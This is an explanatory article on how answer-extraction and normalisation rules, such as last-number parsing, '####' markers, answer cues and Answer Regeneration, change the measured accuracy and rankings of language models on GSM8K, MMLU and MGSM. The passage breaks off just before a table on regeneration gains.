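# How answer-extraction methods change the measured accuracy of language models

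## What happens between a model's response and its score?

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with short known answers, such as numbers or letters, and a model's score is normally the percentage of questions it gets right. The model's output is often much longer than the known answer, with several lines of working and a conclusion that is sometimes restated. Answer extraction turns this output into the single answer that an evaluator marks right or wrong. The extraction rule is the exact procedure for doing this, including any tidying of the result.

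The extraction rule can change the score even when the model stays the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three rules to the same saved responses, and the resulting accuracies differed by up to 36 points.

It is hard for a program to judge whether a response means the same as the answer key. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by maintainers of a widely used evaluation library, explains that one idea can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for telling whether two wordings agree are themselves language models. Many benchmarks therefore ask for an answer short enough for a program to compare with the key, but the program must first find that answer in the response.

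### Tokens, models and benchmarks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. From the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, software picks a token (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends or reaches the generation cap, the largest number of tokens the evaluator allows. An evaluator can therefore get either generated text or the probabilities of particular continuations from a model, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains.

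Those continuations can be longer than one token. If x is the prompt and y a possible answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, then

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

On a multiple-choice question, Biderman and colleagues score each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given everything before it. They take the option with the highest total, so the model does not have to write a reply.

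Three kinds of model appear below. A base model has had only the first stage of training, predicting the next token in a very large body of text, and it continues a prompt as it would any other document. It may keep writing well past the answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) found that nearly all the outputs of one small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, continued until they hit the token limit. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, and usually receives its prompt inside a chat template, fixed markup that presents the text as a user's turn. A reasoning model has been trained, commonly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and as a result writes long working, often in a separate block, before it answers.

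The benchmarks include GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). MMLU has 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). MMLU-Pro, a harder successor from 2024, has up to ten options per question, lettered A to J.

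GSM8K is no longer a hard test. Verma measured 93% on it for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. If anything, this makes extraction errors matter more, because when good models differ by only a point or two in true accuracy, extraction errors in 3% of responses can hide the difference.

### An arithmetic question

One question in a Hugging Face copy of GSM8K is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How many dollars does she make a day? The reference answer is 18.

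The prompt comes first. EvalScope, an evaluation framework, adds to the question a request to reason step by step and to put the final answer within `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a result. Suppose the model then produces this (invented) output:

`Janet has 16 - 3 - 4 = 9 eggs left to sell. At $2 each, she makes \boxed{$18.00} a day.`

That reply contains six numbers, and the extraction method must select one. A marker rule accepts an answer only after a set string such as "####" or "The answer is", or inside `\boxed{}`; here it takes `$18.00`. Last-number parsing takes the final numeric expression in the response, which here is the same. If the model had added that this comes to 126 dollars a week, the marker rule would still have returned 18.00, but last-number parsing would have returned 126.

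Normalisation then strips the dollar sign and trailing zeros from `$18.00`, leaving `18`. Without this step, a program that compares strings would mark `$18.00` wrong against a key of `18`. Verma gives `18`, `$18` and `18.0` as forms of one correct answer. The official solutions are no more uniform than the models' answers. In one that Hugging Face displays, the same sum appears as `22500` and `22,500` in a single line. A normalisation rule must therefore also cover commas, minus signs, units and percentages.

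The last step compares the extracted answer with the answer key. Here both are 18, so the question gets one mark, and the score is the average mark over the whole test. The mark depends only on the final number. Cobbe and colleagues, who labelled solutions this way to train a grading model, warn that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning and still count as correct. This is a limit of the answer key, so no extraction rule can fix it.

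### A four-option question

Hugging Face illustrates MMLU with a question about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct answer is A, through the GLUT4 transporter proteins. The other options are only in the presence of insulin (B), through an enzyme (C), and through a different family of transporters (D).

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice reply much as they would score a reply to the GSM8K problem about Janet's eggs. They let the model write, find a letter in its response, convert "(a)" or "A." to "A", and compare that with the correct answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a current pipeline that uses fixed patterns and a second language model to reduce multiple-choice replies to a letter and GSM8K replies to a number.

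Hendrycks and colleagues used a different method when they introduced the benchmark. Their prompt named the subject, gave up to five solved examples, presented the question with its options and ended with "Answer: ". They then compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest as the prediction, so the model did not need to generate any text. For example, if the four probabilities are 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the prediction is A, and it is marked correct if A is the right answer.

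The other 0.30 of the probability in this example is on tokens that are not options, and the procedure ignores it. On another question, the most probable token could be one that is not an option, as in Hugging Face's made-up example where it is "Zygote". The model would still get the point if the procedure compared only the four letters and the right one was the most probable of them, but not if the procedure generated the most probable token and checked it against the answer key.

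### Three families of procedure

The simplest extraction methods take the answer from the text of the model's reply. They need no special access, so they work on a closed model behind a web page. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* saved whole rendered pages from chatbots and extracted the answers afterwards. Reading the text also seems to be the usual method today, at least for one kind of result. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases of reasoning models and of models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which contained 17 multiple-choice results from outside the domain of that training. Thirteen came from generated text and one from probabilities; the releases did not give the method for the other three.

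Another family of methods adds an answer cue, a short phrase such as "Answer:", just before the point where the answer should come. If the cue goes at the end of the prompt, the evaluator only needs control of the prompt. In forced continuation, the evaluator appends the cue to text the model has already written and has the model continue from there. This requires an interface that accepts a partial reply as the model's own. Anyone who runs an open model can use forced continuation, but with a closed service it depends on what the provider allows.

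Option-probability scoring takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, as in the original MMLU procedure. The method doesn't need a written reply, but it does need the probabilities. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces do not expose them, which leads evaluators to score generated text instead. The method also needs a fixed list of options. Janet's question has none, so an evaluator would first have to write some wrong answers.

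An evaluation can combine methods from different families. The original MMLU evaluation uses both an answer cue and option-probability scoring, and forced continuation is usually followed by a rule that extracts a number or letter from the new text.

### When the rule makes mistakes

Call the answer that a careful human reader would take from a response its intended answer. Three quantities then fix the score:

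- p, the share of intended answers that are right
- r, the chance that the extraction rule credits a right answer
- f, the chance that it credits a wrong or absent one

**measured accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·f**

The first term is credit that the model earned. The second is accidental credit, given when the response contained a wrong answer or none but the rule still picked out something that matched the key. How often that happens depends partly on the benchmark. A stray letter matches the key of a four-option question about one time in four, while a stray number seldom matches a GSM8K key. The formula assumes that every question is counted, so it doesn't fit the pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which drops responses from which it cannot extract an answer. With option-probability scoring, there may be no written response, and the formula then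 fits only if "intended answer" means the one the model would have written.

None of this is new mathematics. It is the standard treatment of an imperfect medical test, with r as the test's sensitivity and 1 − f as its specificity, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. If r and f are known, and r is larger than f, the formula runs backwards, a correction they credit to Rogan and Gladen (1978):

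p = (measured accuracy − f) / (r − f)

They also show that a score comes out too high when (1 − p)·f, the share of responses that are wrong but marked correct, is larger than p·(1 − r), the share that are right but marked wrong, and too low when it is smaller. In their example, f = 0.30 and r = 0.90, so scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above it. If the rule rarely credits a wrong answer, this threshold is much lower. With f = 0.02 and the same r, it is about 17%, so nearly any competent model would score below its true accuracy.

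Now take two invented models and one extraction rule.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended answers that are right (p) | 90% | 86% |
| Right answers credited (r) | 90% | 99% |
| Wrong or absent answers credited (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Measured accuracy | 81.2% | 85.4% |

On 1,000 questions, A gives 900 right answers. The rule credits 810 of them, plus 2 of A's 100 wrong answers, for a total of 812. B gives 860 right answers. The rule credits about 851 of them, plus about 3 of B's 140 wrong answers, for a total of 854. A is four points more accurate than B but scores about four points lower. This could happen simply because B puts almost every answer in a box, while A ends one response in ten with an ordinary sentence that the rule cannot parse. If the rule had credited 95% of A's right answers, A would have scored slightly higher than B.

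Suppose instead that the rule is equally bad for both models, with r = 0.90 for B as well. B's score falls to 77.7%, and A leads again. When r and f are the same for two models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by r − f, here 4 × 0.88, or about 3.5 points. Both scores are too low and the gap is slightly too small, but the ranking stays correct as long as r is larger than f. A rule that fails often can therefore distort rankings less than one that fails rarely but mostly on one model.

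Such reversals also occur with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B got 76.6% right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 71.8%, but when Mistral Large graded the same responses, it scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It credited about 75% of Gemma's right answers and 99% of Qwen's. With these rates and the matching values of f (0.65 and 0.61), the formula predicts scores of roughly 72% and 88%. The fit is loose because Fiedler estimated the rates on a separate third of the questions, but the formula predicts the same reversal. Mistral Large's task was harder than extraction, because it saw the reasoning with the final letter removed and had to judge whether the reasoning led to the right option, so we can't use these values of f to estimate f for an ordinary extraction rule.

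Lyu applied different extraction rules to the same outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both had answered 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. In Lyu's example, the base model ends with a sentence giving option B and its text, while the trained model ends with `\boxed{B}`. Under a rule that accepts only boxed answers, training seemed to raise accuracy by 30.6 points. Under a rule that accepts an answer either in a box or stated in a sentence, the gain was 9.8 points. Lyu thinks even that is too high, because the rule missed some options that the base model had written on a line of their own. Under a third rule, which accepts only a line beginning "Answer:", training appeared to lower accuracy by 1.8 points, but the prompt had not requested that format.

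The cause is a difference in r. Across the multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 26.6% of the base models' readable answers were in responses that contained a box, compared with 58.3% for the trained models. For a rule that reads only boxes, r can't be much higher than those shares. Pooled over four such pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain measured with rules from public evaluation code disappeared under the rule that reads both forms.

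On a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, the figure was 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to. One pair isn't enough to tell whether size, recipe or base model made the difference, but researchers can't assume that a correction from one pair of models applies to another, so they have to measure r for each pair.

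## What does last-number parsing get right and wrong?

Last-number parsing works without an agreed answer format because a model that solves a word problem usually gives its result at the end. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) scored 1,000 GSM8K questions this way. The method extracts the wrong number when another number follows the answer. A rule that looks for an answer marker avoids this problem but misses answers without one.

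### The two rules step by step

XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, includes a short program with both rules for GSM8K. Under either rule, the program keeps only the last 300 characters of the response, because searching long texts is slow. Last-number parsing then works like this:

1. Find every run of digits, commas and full stops, including a minus sign if one comes directly before it.
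2. Go through the runs from the end, skipping any that is just a full stop.
3. Return the first run left, exactly as the model wrote it.

The marker rule has different steps:

1. Find every such run that comes directly after "####" and a space.
2. Take the last one, or return nothing if there are none.
3. Delete the commas and return the rest.

The program then checks whether the result is the same string as the key. The marker "####" comes from GSM8K's own solutions, which put it before the final number. Evaluators also use other markers. EvalScope uses a box, and *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026) told models to end with "The final answer is" and took the number after those words.

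Now suppose a model ends its response with "The answer is $18 per day, or $126 over 7 days", and the key is 18.

| Rule | Extracted answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Last number | 7 | Wrong |
| Number after "####" | None | Wrong |
| Number directly after "The answer is" | None | Wrong |
| Same, after deleting dollar signs | 18 | Right |

The last number is the count of days, so cleaning up the extracted result couldn't correct it. The third rule fails because of the dollar sign. The pattern in *Min-$k$ Sampling* has the same weakness because it allows minus signs, thousands commas and decimals but not a currency sign. XTuner's marker rule deletes dollar signs, but only after it has found a number, and it can't find one in `#### $18`.

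Developers also use these rules in training. Oumi, another training library, uses almost the same code in a reward function, which gives the model credit when the extracted answer matches the key. With the marker rule, that reward depends on both the "####" format and the arithmetic, so training could raise scores the way Lyu found with boxes.

### Normalising the number

Small omissions in normalisation can cause many correct answers to be marked wrong. XTuner's marker rule deletes commas, but its last-number rule doesn't, so a final "1,200" stays `1,200` and fails against a key of `1200`. A response that ends "She makes $18." gives `18.` with the full stop attached, which also fails. If the response ends "She makes 18 dollars, as expected.", the program skips the full stop and returns the comma as the answer. A few more lines of code would fix these faults in this one program, but someone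 has to anticipate each case.

Decimals cause a similar problem. A student reports in a DeepLearning.AI course forum post, *Output returned by model is set to float, but compared to ints*, that the grading code turned a model's answer into 109.0 and then marked it wrong because the expected answer was 109. The usual fix is to convert both answers to numbers before comparing them. The Rust library *oxibonsai-eval 0.1.4* strips commas from the text after the last "####" and reads the result as a number, so 109 and 109.0 match.

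Last-number parsing has more trouble with units. If a response ends with "18 cm^2", it returns the exponent, 2. Even when it finds the right number, it drops the unit, which the comparison may need. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about how long a man will take to peel and cut 60 potatoes if each takes a minute and a half to peel and five seconds to cut. The question doesn't specify a unit, so 95 minutes and 5,700 seconds are both right. Without their units they become 95 and 5700, and only one can match the key.

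### Three rules on one set of responses

To see how much the choice of rule matters, Verma ran Qwen3-8B once on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and saved the responses. The model always took the most probable token and generated at most 512 tokens per response. Verma then scored the same saved responses under three rules, so any differences in the scores came from the rules.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
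|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose phrase-and-equals rule | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed responses whose final value wasn't at the marker. Some of these continued past the marker or gave a later final value, and last-number parsing recovered those answers. The difference of 33 is a net figure, so the two rules may have disagreed on many more responses. For example, last-number parsing might have gained 50 answers and lost 17.

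It isn't clear how many of the 127 responses that last-number parsing marked wrong were real mistakes by the model. Some were probably unfinished, since 3% of responses hit the cap in another experiment where Verma used the same model and cap.

The loose rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign near the end, and used the last number only if it found none of these. It did worst because those patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. Verma describes the rule only in words, but another post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, *Problem in extract_final_answer for Module 3 excersise*, includes code for a similar one. That code checks for a number after "The answer is", then for a number after an equals sign, and then for a number at the very end. In the post, a model answers the question about Janet's ducks by writing "16 - 3 - 4 = 9", and then says that she can sell 9 eggs,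 "which is equal to $18". The code returns 9 because it finds "= 9" before it checks the end of the response. Last-number parsing would have returned 18.

So a rule that accepts more formats isn't necessarily more accurate. But as Verma points out, this result doesn't show that last-number parsing is generally the best choice. Verma also leaves one result for the marker rule unexplained. In the same book's experiment on generation caps, which used the same model, benchmark, cap and software version, Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04%, higher than any of the three scores above. The prompt or the details of the rule may have changed, but the word "strict" isn't enough to tell.

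The choice between these rules can decide which of two models scores higher. *vSkipper* (2026) describes a system for running models that skip some of their layers to save computation. It compares one such model with the ordinary model on the 1,319 GSM8K questions, using both rules from the lm-evaluation-harness library. Skipping layers lowered accuracy by 5.53 points under the rule that takes the last number, but raised it by 5.31 points under the rule that takes the number after "####".

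The layer-skipping model sometimes added a line after its answer, such as "Confidence: 95%", and last-number parsing then returned 95. This happened in 38 responses (2.9%), and never with the ordinary model. The marker rule got no usable answer from 271 of the ordinary model's responses (20.5%) and 121 of the layer-skipping model's (9.2%), often because of a detail as small as the dollar sign in `#### $21`. In the formula for measured accuracy, r was therefore lower for the layer-skipping model under last-number parsing and lower for the ordinary model under the marker rule.

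*vSkipper* therefore combined them, using the marker rule where it returned an answer and the last number everywhere else, which changed the estimated loss from skipping layers to 3.26 points. The combination works here because the two rules failed on different responses. Those with a confidence line also had a readable marker. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar but longer sequence for a family of small models. The parser tries several markers in order, including "####", "ANSWER:" and "answer is", before falling back on a number from the end of the text.

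Verma's loose rule also tried a sequence of patterns before falling back on the last number, yet it did much worse, probably because of the patterns it tried first. A model seldom writes "####" anywhere except before its answer, but it may write an equals sign in every line of its working. If an earlier pattern matches the wrong thing, the rule never reaches the fallback.

The LFM2 evaluation also reports a looser score that accepts partial string matches, because Gemma 3 models did badly under exact matching. The looser score may recover answers with stray characters around them, but it could also credit 180 or 118 when the key is 18, which would raise f, the chance of crediting a wrong answer.

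### Why did Qwen3-8B score 19.3%?

Verma's 90.37% for Qwen3-8B seems to support last-number parsing, but *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.3% for the same model on GSM8K. It used the "flexible" rule in lm-evaluation-harness, the library's version of last-number parsing. The paper tested five reasoning models, including two 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen3.

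| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek, Llama 8B | DeepSeek, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (marker) | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Flexible (last number) | 33.3% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Answer phrases | 89.6% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% |

The answer-phrase rule looks for phrases such as "the answer is" and "correct answer:", and Jo and colleagues adapted it to handle dollar signs, commas and decimal points. It gave Qwen3-8B a score of 91.9%, which suggests that the model's arithmetic was fine. Answer Regeneration, in which the model states its answer again after an answer cue, gave a similar 91.1%. If the flexible and answer-phrase rules were applied to the same responses, as the paper's description suggests, the flexible rule marked only about a fifth of the right answers as correct (19.3 / 91.9 = 0.21).

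The choice of extraction rule also changed the ranking. DeepSeek's Qwen3-based model beat Qwen3-8B by 66 points under the flexible rule but lost to it by 8.5 points under the answer-phrase rule. Both DeepSeek models scored slightly higher under the flexible rule, so neither rule gave the higher score for every model.

The two experiments on Qwen3-8B differ in several ways, so the gap between 90.37% and 19.3% doesn't measure the effect of any single change. Jo and colleagues had the model reason at length before answering, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and allowed 4,096 tokens. The prompts, or at least their effects, must also have differed, because "####" was common in the responses Verma collected and almost absent from those Jo and colleagues collected. Unfinished responses are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. In Jo and colleagues' tests on MMLU, only 6.2% of Qwen3-8B's responses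 ended before the reasoning was complete, and on GSM8K the answer-phrase rule found many correct answers.

One possible cause is the dollar sign. LaTeX uses `$$` to open and close a formula on its own line, and Jo and colleagues show an answer from Qwen3-32B to an MMLU question that contains both `$$` and `\boxed{}`. Suppose a GSM8K response ends like this:

`$$\boxed{18}$$`

XTuner's last-number pattern doesn't include the dollar sign, so it returns 18. But a programmer who wants to catch prices might well allow dollar signs in numbers. A pattern that accepts any run of two or more digits, commas, full stops and dollar signs finds three "numbers" here, `$$`, `18` and `$$`, and returns the last. Normalisation then deletes the dollar signs, leaving an empty string, and the program marks the response wrong. An inline formula such as `$18$` would still give 18 after normalisation, because the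 digits and dollar signs form a single run.

The flexible GSM8K pattern in lm-evaluation-harness probably allows dollar signs in this way. That would fit the results, since the failure would mainly affect models that tend to end with a displayed formula. It would also fit the comparison in *vSkipper*, where the library's last-number rule misread none of the ordinary model's 1,319 responses.

Still, this is only a possible cause. Jo and colleagues print their patterns for lettered options but not the one for GSM8K, and they show no GSM8K responses. Anyone with the saved responses could check this quickly by deleting every `$$` and rescoring them. The dollar signs would be the explanation if Qwen3-8B's score rose to about 90%, but if it barely changed, something else must have followed the answers.

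### Separators and digits in other languages

Even a rule that finds the right number can misread it if the rule is designed for English notation. Peter and colleagues studied this with MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems professionally translated into ten other languages. They started with a program from the data science platform Kaggle. It searches for an answer word in the right language, such as "Réponse" in French, deletes all commas from the text that follows, takes the last number and removes any zeros at the end of a decimal.

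Last-number parsing can handle English number formats, but it misreads some used in other languages. A French response may write two thousand as `2.000`. The program treats the full stop as a decimal point, removes the zeros and returns 2. If the response uses a space, as in `2 000`, the program sees two numbers and returns `000`. If it gives a price as `18,00`, the program deletes the comma and turns 18 into 1800. Bengali has its own digits, which models often used. In these digits, 18 is ১৮, and a program must convert each digit before the answer can match a key of `18`.

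The researchers wrote a new rule that takes the last number anywhere in the response, drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, and deletes the remaining separators. They also converted Bengali digits. They separately corrected errors in the questions and their translations, but the scores below are for the original questions, so only the extraction rule differs.

| Model and language | Kaggle rule | New rule |
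|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, French | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% |

With the Kaggle rule, GPT-5 seemed to be 17.6 points worse at arithmetic in French than in English. The new rule alone reduced the gap to 7.6 points, and correcting the questions as well reduced it to 1.2. For Gemma 3 27B in Bengali, correcting the questions alone did not meaningfully improve the score (44.0%), but doing both raised it to 91.2%. Someone who read only the original scores would have concluded that Gemma could hardly do grade-school arithmetic in Bengali.

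The size of the correction is hard to guess from a language's conventions. German also writes two thousand as 2.000, yet the new rule changed no German scores for any of the 11 systems, presumably because they wrote German answers as plain digits. The new rule also stopped requiring the answer word, which may explain some of the gains. But in English, where separators weren't a problem, the new rule left nine systems' scores unchanged and raised the other two by less than a point, so the answer word probably mattered little, at least there.

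The rule suits MGSM because every answer in that test is a whole number. But it removes decimal points, so it would turn 2.5 into 25 and 18.0 into 180. Peter and colleagues say it needs revising before anyone applies it to a new task.

### Checking whether two answers are equal

In harder mathematics, one answer can have many correct forms, so stripping characters is not enough. An equivalence checker converts the extracted answer and the reference answer into mathematical expressions and tests whether they have the same value. It accepts 0.5 for 1/2, which a string comparison would reject.

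Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports what happened when a large public ranking adopted such a checker. The ranking included MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 difficult high-school and university problems. The old procedure required a response to state its result as "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It then converted the answer with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and compared it with the answer key. It couldn't read some intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

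Hugging Face replaced this with Math-Verify, its own tool for extracting and comparing answers, and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. The gain was largest in algebra, at 8.27 points, which Hugging Face attributes to answers written as sets and matrices. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed substantially. The ranking has since closed and its models are old, but few comparisons of extraction rules have covered so many models.

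Some of this gain came from finding answers rather than comparing them better. The old procedure failed on DeepSeek's models because it couldn't find answers in `\boxed{}`, where those models usually put them. Hugging Face changed both steps at once, so the average gain of 4.66 points doesn't show how much each contributed. A higher score also doesn't prove that the new procedure is more accurate, because crediting more wrong answers would raise scores too. Hugging Face gives convincing examples of right answers that the old procedure rejected, but no error rate against human labels. Verma prefers equivalence checking to string comparison in principle, but recommends testing any checker on a sample of hand-labelled responses, including some with units, intermediate numbers and more than one box.

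That sample should also include percentages. Math-Verify converts "100%" to 1, which is mathematically correct. But the answer key for a question that asks for a percentage may be 25, so an evaluator needs to check that "25%" still matches it.

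## What changes when an answer cue is added after the model's reasoning?

A pattern can find an answer only in a format that its author anticipated. Forced continuation gets round this by having the model state its answer again, straight after words that the evaluator chose. It works like this:

1. Let the model respond to the question as usual, and save the response.
2. Join the question, the response and an answer cue into one text. If a reasoning model stopped in the middle of its thinking, first add the marker that closes the thinking block.
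3. Have the model continue this text for a few tokens, or compare the probabilities of the permitted options as the next token.
4. Normalise the result and compare it with the key.

Suppose a response about Janet's ducks ends "So she makes $18 a day, or $126 a week." Last-number parsing returns 126. If the evaluator appends "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", the model will probably continue with 18, because the question asked for a daily amount. The extraction rule then only has to take the first number after the cue.

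The cue works best inside the model's own unfinished reply. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) also tested an answer prefix in the user's message, after which the model starts a new reply. With the prefix there, models were no more likely to give only an answer than when the evaluators told them to.

### The second prompt

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which made the phrase "Let's think step by step" famous, uses two prompts. The first asks the model to reason. The second repeats the first, adds the model's reasoning, and ends with a cue that fits the answer format, such as the one about arabic numerals above. The method still needed a small extraction rule, which took 375 if the model continued with "probably 375 and 376". *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) kept this second step, with the same cue for numbers.

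Prompts with solved examples usually don't need an answer cue, because the examples end in "The answer is" and the model copies that wording. Kojima and colleagues gave no examples, so they had to add a cue after the model's reasoning.

They also checked how much the wording of the cue mattered. With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, they ran most tests twice, once with a cue that named the expected format and once with a plain "The answer is". These are four of the results, in percent:

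| Test | No reasoning, format cue | No reasoning, plain cue | Reasoning, format cue | Reasoning, plain cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 33.6 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 | 87.8 |

Across the 11 tests with both figures, changing the cue moved the score by at most 5.7 points when the model had reasoned first, and by as much as 41.6 points when it hadn't. StrategyQA and Coin Flip consist of yes/no questions, so a score near 12% is far below what guessing would achieve. Presumably most of the continuations that led to such low scores contained neither "yes" nor "no".

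The weak baseline distorts the paper's main comparison. On StrategyQA, reasoning seems to raise accuracy by 42 points with the format cue but lowers it by 2 points with the plain cue. The model is old, but the same distortion is possible whenever an evaluator compares two conditions and the cue works in only one of them.

### Using a cue to locate an answer

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, instead used the cue to locate the answer within a response. They generated ten responses to each question and preferred those where the model was most confident in its answer tokens, so they had to identify those tokens. They could either take the last number or append "So the answer is" and match the continuation to a stretch of the original response. The second method can only find an answer that is already in the response.

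*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared taking the last number, or the final yes or no, with using an answer cue in this method, which chooses among ten responses by confidence score. On a yes/no test about sports, the cue lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, and on two arithmetic tests it often removed most of the method's advantage over ordinary decoding. The cue also changed the confidence scores, and therefore which response was chosen, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often the cue misread an answer.

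### Answer Regeneration

Answer Regeneration, by Jo and colleagues, is the fullest test of forced continuation as an extraction method. After a reasoning model responds, they switch off its thinking mode and give it the original prompt and its own output, followed by "Answer:". For multiple-choice questions, they can then compare the probabilities of the options. For numerical questions, they let the model generate an answer and strip any LaTeX commands from it.

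They compared this with five extraction rules, using the five reasoning models and the 4,096-token cap already described. If a rule found no answer, the response counted as wrong. On MMLU, the rules were:

- strict: the text after a set phrase such as "The answer is"
- flexible: an option letter in brackets, such as (C)
- instructed format: a letter in an "answer" field that the prompt asked for
- answer phrases: a wider set of phrases, including "(C) is correct"
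- last letter: the last A, B, C or D that stands alone.

The instructed format changes both the prompt and the extraction rule, so its scores come from different responses. The table compares regeneration with each model's highest-scoring extraction rule, which on MMLU-Pro was always an additional rule built into lm-evaluation-harness. All scores are percentages.

| Test and method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek, Llama 8B | DeepSeek, Qwen3 8B |
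|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, best rule | 82.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| MMLU, regenerated | 87.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, best rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, regenerated | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 43.6 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K, best rule | 93.5 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 69.2 | 85.8 |
| GSM8K, regenerated | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

Regeneration scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best extraction rule for each model on MMLU, and 0.3 to 8.1 points higher on MMLU-Pro. This is a demanding comparison, because an evaluator who has to choose one rule in advance won't always pick the best one for each model. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the answer-phrase rule gave DeepSeek's Llama model 37.6%, 6 points less than regeneration.

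The one exception is on GSM8K, where the answer-phrase rule beat regeneration by 0.8 points, or about 11 questions, for Qwen3-8B. So a well-fitted pattern can match regeneration without the extra call when the answers are plain numbers. But the same rule was 13 points worse than regeneration for DeepSeek's Llama model, which nobody could have known without testing it.

The MMLU-Pro results also help explain why researchers fail to reproduce published scores. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had published 79.8% for Qwen3-32B. When Jo and colleagues applied the firm's extraction rules to their own responses, they got 63.0%, compared with 77.0% from regeneration. The prompts also differed, so extraction may not account for the whole gap with the published score, but the choice of extraction method changed the score on these responses by 14 percentage points.

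### Does the extra call find an answer or produce one?

An answer cue can raise the score without making it more accurate. The extra call can recover an answer that the response stated in a form the extraction rule missed. It can also get the model to choose when its response ended with "either A or D", or to produce an answer that its reasoning never reached. Only the first of these is answer extraction in the ordinary sense. In the other two cases, the model does more work on the question, so the score describes the model plus the extra step. An evaluator may well want to include that step, but should know that it affects the score.

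On MMLU, the answer cue may produce an answer that the reasoning never reached. Comparing option probabilities always gives a letter, whatever the reasoning contains, and these models can often pick the right one without reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 72.2% with no reasoning, and Qwen3-32B scored 78.4%.

Unfinished responses are the obvious place to look for answers that the cue produced. In Jo and colleagues' MMLU test, between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses ended before the model finished reasoning, mostly because it had started to repeat itself. The best extraction rules got only 25% to 42% of these right. Regeneration did better, even when the reasoning contained no explicit final answer.

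Jo and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of how much this matters. The second row below shows the accuracy regeneration would need on unfinished responses for those responses to account for its whole MMLU gain. The last row shows the gain over the best rule when a small model makes the extra call instead. They tried three small models, with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters.

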